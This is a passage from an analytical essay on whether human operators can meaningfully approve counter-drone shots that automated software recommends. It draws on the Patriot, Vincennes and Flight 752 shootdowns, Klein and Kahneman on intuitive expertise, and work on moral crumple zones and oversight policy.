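In the second arrangement, the operator gives up several decisions as well as five button presses. As with any plan approved in advance, the software judges whether each routine track is hostile and when to engage it. Here it also picks the weapon from those the commander allows and decides which tracks need the operator's attention. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a similar problem, the "triage trap", in which commanders cannot weigh an option that the software filtered out before it reached them.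 In this arrangement, an operator who never sees a routine track cannot notice that the software has mistaken a police drone for a hostile one.

The weapons used against the five routine drones would count as autonomous under the American directive, though its exemption for supervised defence of a base might cover them. The supervisor would need a way to stop those engagements, such as a "hold all" button and a list of what the software is about to do. The operator would spend 24 seconds on the doubtful track and have little time to use either, so another person should watch the list.

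## Whether approval at this speed is only a formality

In the example with six drones, the operator did more good by judging one drone carefully than by approving all six. A sceptic would go further and argue that four-second approvals involve no judgement at all:

1. In a mass attack, an operator has only a few seconds for each drone.
2. Judging whether a recommendation is right takes longer than that.
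3. The software is usually more accurate than a hurried person.
4. An approval that cannot change the outcome for the better is not control.

The sceptic concludes that required approval adds delay and somebody to blame, but no judgement.

The first three premises are empirical, and tests at a real console could disprove any of them. The fourth is moral, because it depends on why we want a human to decide. If the empirical premises held for every recommendation, an operator in a mass attack could only guess, and overriding software that is usually right on the basis of a guess does more harm than good. But these premises describe typical cases, and a rule requiring approval also covers slow drones, single drones and errors obvious at a glance.

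### How often there are only a few seconds

Many engagements involve one or two drones. A single drone hit Tower 22, and the military shot down a single drone at Fort Hancock. Officials credited one laser with stopping 11 drones in less than two weeks, an average of roughly one a day, although some may have arrived together. When radar detects a lone hobby quadcopter 3 kilometres away, the operator can have 87 seconds, enough to look at the camera picture and make a phone call.

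The sceptic can answer that a base must prepare for an attack large enough to overwhelm it. DefenceTalk's *US DoD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) quotes Colonel Pelini on future swarms of "hundreds or potentially thousands" of drones. If one operator had to respond to 100 drones within the 24-second window from the earlier example, they would have about a quarter of a second for each, roughly the time a person needs to react to a light.

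A single target can also leave very little time. In January 2020, an Iranian crew operating a short-range Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. By the Iranian account, the operator tried to get authorisation from superiors, could not reach them and fired without it.

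A base could require approval for one or two drones and use a different arrangement in a mass attack, but a person or the software would have to decide when a mass attack had begun. If the software decided by counting tracks, it could mislabel a flock of gulls as drones and turn off the approval step when its labels were least accurate.

### Recognising a threat at a glance

The best reason to think a few seconds may be enough for judgement comes from research on fire commanders by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues in the 1980s. The researchers expected commanders to choose between two options, but most considered only one. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes this as the "recognition-primed decision" model. A commander recognises a situation as familiar, and a plausible action comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out, then does so if they foresee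 no problems. Otherwise, they adjust the action or think of another.

An experienced counter-drone operator might work in the same way. The operator sees an object hanging below a quadcopter, imagines the gun firing, notices the road behind the target and rejects the gun, perhaps within two seconds. But fire commanders thought of the action themselves, while command software recommends it to the operator. The operator can still imagine what would happen next, but may skip recognising the situation.

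Klein later wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting flawed intuition. They agreed that skilled intuition requires reliable cues in the environment and enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback has to be immediate and accurate. The table applies these conditions to a counter-drone console. The answers are estimates based on the earlier examples, since nobody seems to have measured them.

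| What the operator has to judge | Is there a reliable cue? | Does the operator find out afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a bird? | Yes, if the camera picture is clear | Often, if someone keeps watching |
| Is it carrying a weapon? | Usually, at close range | Often, from the wreck |
| Is it a friendly drone? | Only with visible markings or a flight report | Usually, when its owner reports the loss |
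| Does the pilot mean harm? | Rarely | Often never |
| Would the gun fire across a road? | Yes, if the map shows the line of fire | Yes, by looking at the map again |

An operator could therefore learn to spot a bird or a dangerous line of fire very quickly, but practice would help much less with judging the pilot's intentions. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. They cite a review that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts.

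Experience can also reinforce mistaken intuitions. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them, so his predictions came true. Similarly, if a base recorded every object it destroyed as a hostile drone, its operators' intuitions would seem reliable even when they were wrong.

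Few operators have close to a fire commander's decade of practice, least of all military police who watch the console part-time. Drills could provide some of that practice. At eight seconds each, an operator could judge 450 recorded tracks in an hour and learn the right answer after each one, although skill with recordings might not carry over fully to a real attack. The base would have to test the operators' judgment, because Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot tell from their own confidence whether an intuition comes from skill.

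The sceptic is still right about the largest attacks, because even a practised operator cannot judge a recommendation in a quarter of a second. And the Vincennes shootdown, which prompted much of the early research in Klein's own field, was a failure by a professional crew.

### What a less accurate person can add

An operator can improve on the software's decisions despite being much less accurate on average. Suppose the software is right about 980 of 1,000 recommendations, and a hurried operator judging alone would be right about 850. The operator normally approves, and refuses only after hearing of a friendly flight that the software does not know about. If this happens in five of the 20 wrong cases, the number of correct decisions rises to 985.

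The operator's extra information may also be misleading. If reports of friendly flights also coincided with ten real attackers, refusing all 15 shots would prevent five mistakes and let ten hostile drones through. That would be worthwhile only if a mistaken shot did more than twice as much harm as a wrong refusal. The extra information that the Vincennes crew got from their colleagues' spoken reports was wrong.

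Some of what the operator knows could be given to the software. For flight schedules, that is clearly better than relying on somebody's memory. It is harder to enter information from a radio call that comes in ten seconds before the shot, or something a guard has just seen from the gate.

Average accuracy can also hide errors in unusual cases. Bode and Watts explain that designers of air-defence software avoid defining a target too narrowly, because the software could then miss a real missile that flew slightly slower or at a different angle. But a broader definition is more likely to fit a friendly aircraft. The Patriot criteria that matched the British Tornado in 2003 covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have. A test made up mostly of ordinary missiles could have given an excellent average without revealing the problem.

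The Iranian case gives the sceptic some support. An Iranian commander said the crew had mistaken Flight 752 for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think this suggests that the crew was operating the system manually, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have classified it as one. If so, a frightened crew made an error the software would have avoided. But in automatic mode the Tor-M1 reportedly targets anything it does not recognise as friendly, so it might also have fired at the airliner.

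The software is probably more accurate than a hurried person on routine tracks. No public test appears to have compared them on the same drones, birds and friendly aircraft, so it is unknown how large the software's advantage is or how much of it remains in unusual cases.

### Blame without control

Even if approvals never improved the outcome, a base might want them because they let a person stop an engagement, make somebody accountable, and keep people involved enough to learn.

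The ability to stop a mistaken shot is valuable even if an operator uses it only once in 1,000 engagements, just as a train needs an emergency brake that the driver almost never uses. Because such a stop improves the outcome, it is a reason to doubt that approvals are useless, but it doesn't justify keeping approvals that never improve the outcome. A sceptic can also drop the approvals and keep the "hold all" button for stopping shots.

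Accountability is harder to defend. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and the instrument the operators used instead misled them. A presidential commission identified wider problems with the plant, but newspapers blamed human error.

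After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later found that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the self-driving mode had disabled the car's own automatic braking.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed a computer error. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately.

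If a counter-drone shot killed someone, it would be news within hours, and the log would record who had pressed "approve". Three days after Iran shot down Flight 752, its foreign minister attributed the disaster to "human error". Bode and Watts object that talk of individual mistakes distracts from how the technology shapes such decisions.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often it happens, and the operators in them did make mistakes. But the cases do weaken the argument that approval is worth having for accountability. Blaming an operator is fair only if that operator could have known better and acted in time. An approval that could not have improved the outcome records the operator's name without identifying who was responsible.

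The prospect of blame might make operators more careful, but Dobos and colleagues describe a concern they call "moral buffering", in which people take less care because they feel they share responsibility with a machine. They also describe "moral deskilling", the fear that people who leave ethical decisions to software will gradually lose the ability to make them. Their experiment with Australian cadets did not test either idea.

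Operators can lose skills they don't use, which is a reason to give them real decisions, but approving six shots in 24 seconds is poor practice at making decisions. Drills would give better practice without delaying a live shot.

### Opposite conclusions from the same weakness

People who agree that hurried approval is weak disagree about what to do. Officers and companies that favour more automation want software to handle whatever is too fast for people. Pelini suggested in 2021 that a counter-drone system might give the operator solutions as quickly as possible or "operate within a set of parameters". An article in The Independent making the industry's case proposes that automation handle speed, repetition and data processing, while people supply context, judgement and ethical responsibility. It warns that adversaries who disregard rules will not wait for an ethical debate. This division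 of labour is sensible unless the judgement itself has to be fast, as when software has mislabelled a friendly drone that is 12 seconds away.

In one documented case, requiring approval weakened a defence. Bode and Watts report that after the Patriot shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force's controlling authority before firing. Hawley, the psychologist who worked on Patriot, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly. But the delay came from asking another organisation, and approval by the person at the console would take less time.

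Bode and Watts agree with much of the sceptic's description. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and studied the shootdowns of airliners and military aircraft by four kinds of system. They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding. Control has also come to mean less over time, as each upgrade has automated more tasks. They argue that at machine speed, a requirement for approval can become only a brief chance to veto. A US law from 1987 requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences such as Patriot use lethal fire, but does not define the phrase. Hawley thinks the military can satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

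But Bode and Watts want more human control, whereas the sceptic would drop the approval. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak and what is happening around them, and that they can question the system's choices. Without these conditions, they say, operators are "set up to fail".

Their detailed cases are all disasters, so the cases are good evidence that approval can fail but don't show how often operators prevent a mistake. The conditions they propose would also hamper defence against a mass drone attack. If nobody can question 100 recommendations in 24 seconds, applying those conditions strictly could forbid the only defence fast enough to work.

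Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, makes a related argument about civilian decisions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He finds that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

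Green therefore wants scrutiny to begin before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit its case for public review. For counter-drone software, human approval of every shot would count as a safeguard only after tests had shown that operators refused wrong recommendations. The department that buys the software usually has time for such a review, although a base already under attack does not.

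### Judgement in earlier choices

Another response is for people to make the judgement before a drone appears. A commander can decide where the gun may fire, which kinds of drone it may engage and for how many hours, and what happens if the operator does not answer. In the earlier worked example, raising the penalty for destroying a harmless object from 4 to 5 was enough to stop the software from firing at an unidentified drone. A commander could spend a week discussing that choice with lawyers and engineers, which an operator cannot weigh in four seconds.

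Bode and Watts discuss two reports from 2020 that treat such limits as one part of human control, alongside supervision while the weapon is in use. One is by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the other is by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Limits also place responsibility on the person who chose the setting, who had more control because they had time to refuse it.

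Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, because limits set beforehand can fail. The 2003 shootdowns support both this view and the case for setting better limits earlier. The Army had chosen broad criteria, narrow training and weak rules of engagement long before the Tornado appeared, so better choices then might have saved it. But once the Army had chosen badly, only the crew could correct the mistakes.

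Approving a setting can also be a formality. A commander who accepts a manufacturer's default penalty without knowing it exists exercises no more judgment than an operator who approves a recommendation without reading it. One remedy would be to run a month of recorded tracks through the software under two settings and show the commander which objects it would have fired at under each. The commander might then have to choose, for example, between a setting that fires at two police drones and a stricter one that spares them but misses an attacker.

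No setting can cover every police drone that arrives unannounced. But a ban on firing across the road protects the people on it even if the software misidentifies the drone or the operator never looks at the map.

### When nobody is on board the target

Many people find automated air defence less troubling than other automated weapons because, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put it, such systems target "munitions rather than people". Shooting down a harmless drone normally destroys only property, while failing to stop an armed one may kill people. The objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person is also weaker when the intended target is a machine.

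The target may not be what the operator thinks it is. The people who fired at the Tornado and Flight 752 believed they were shooting at missiles. Even when the target is correctly identified, bullets, wreckage and any explosive the drone was carrying can fall on people below.

Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 10,000 shots at supposed drones hits a light aircraft with two people on board, and one in 2,000 kills one person on the ground. Over 10,000 shots, two people would die in the air and five on the ground. If the aircraft were an airliner with 150 passengers, the deaths in the air would far outnumber those on the ground. At a remote desert base with no air traffic nearby, both death tolls could be close to zero, and the case for requiring approval of each shot would be much weaker.

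The likelihood of such accidents differs from base to base and has to be estimated from evidence. Deciding how many mistaken shots are acceptable to prevent one successful attack is a moral question, and it is harder when the shots protect people living on the base but endanger people living outside it.

Mistaking an airliner for a drone is the deadliest error, but it may also be among the easiest to recognise, because almost anyone with a clear camera picture can tell an airliner from a quadcopter in a second. A Patriot crew, by contrast, saw aircraft and missiles only as symbols on a screen.
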